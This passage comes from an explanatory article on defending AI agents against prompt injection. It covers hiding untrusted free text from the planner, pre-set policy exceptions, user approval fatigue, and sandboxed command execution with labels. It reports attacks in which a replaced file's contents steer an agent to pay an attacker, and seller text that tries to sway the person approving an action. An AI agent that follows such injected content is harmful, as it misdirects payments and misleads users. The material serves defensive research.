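Narrow types alone aren't enough for many tasks. In the tests by Choudhary and colleagues, the agent asked an average of 11 questions per task about untrusted content, and 47.6% of these questions needed free-text answers. The system hides this text from the planning model and uses it only to fill in a text field or give the user a final answer. An attacker who controls the text therefore can't use it to choose another action, but can still put false statements into a product description.

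Randori sets its exceptions before it reads any untrusted data, so a malicious page can't add one. Even so, Garby and colleagues recorded two successful attacks in 1,296 runs. Both involved a request to read a file and pay the recipient named in it, after an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking the exception stopped the attack but would also have blocked payment of an honest bill. To tell the two apart, the system would need other evidence, such as a list of the customer's usual payees.

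### Asking a person

A system can ask the user whenever an action would break a policy, instead of relying on exceptions decided in advance. This works only if users read the requests. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a problem in itself, but it makes a harmful request easy to miss.

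Labels can reduce approval requests by identifying actions that are safe without approval. Kim and colleagues tested labels on an agent that runs commands on a computer, comparing them with a permissive sandbox, a restricted environment that lets the agent take most actions but requires the user's approval for any it can't guarantee to be safe. On office-style tasks, labels cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8, while the completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points. On a benchmark of technical tasks, approvals per completed task fell by a factor of 22.5 and the completion rate by 9.7 percentage points. In a separate test where the agent could not ask for approval, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker had full control of the model's outputs after the injection.

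The system also asks the user more useful questions. A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, so Kim and colleagues let the command run but hold back its changes to files. The user then sees which protected files would change and decides whether to keep the changes. The system blocks suspicious network requests before sending them, because nobody can take back information once it has left the computer. It then tells the agent where the blocked request was going, so that the agent can ask for permission to try again.

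An attacker may also try to influence the person who gives approval. A seller's page quoted in an approval request could claim that the retailer has already checked the product. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* calls for interfaces that resist such manipulation. The retailer could build the confirmation screen from its own records, showing the kettle's name and price and the delivery address, without any text from the seller's page. The customer would then notice an order for descaling kits, but could not tell whether the kettle was the quietest.
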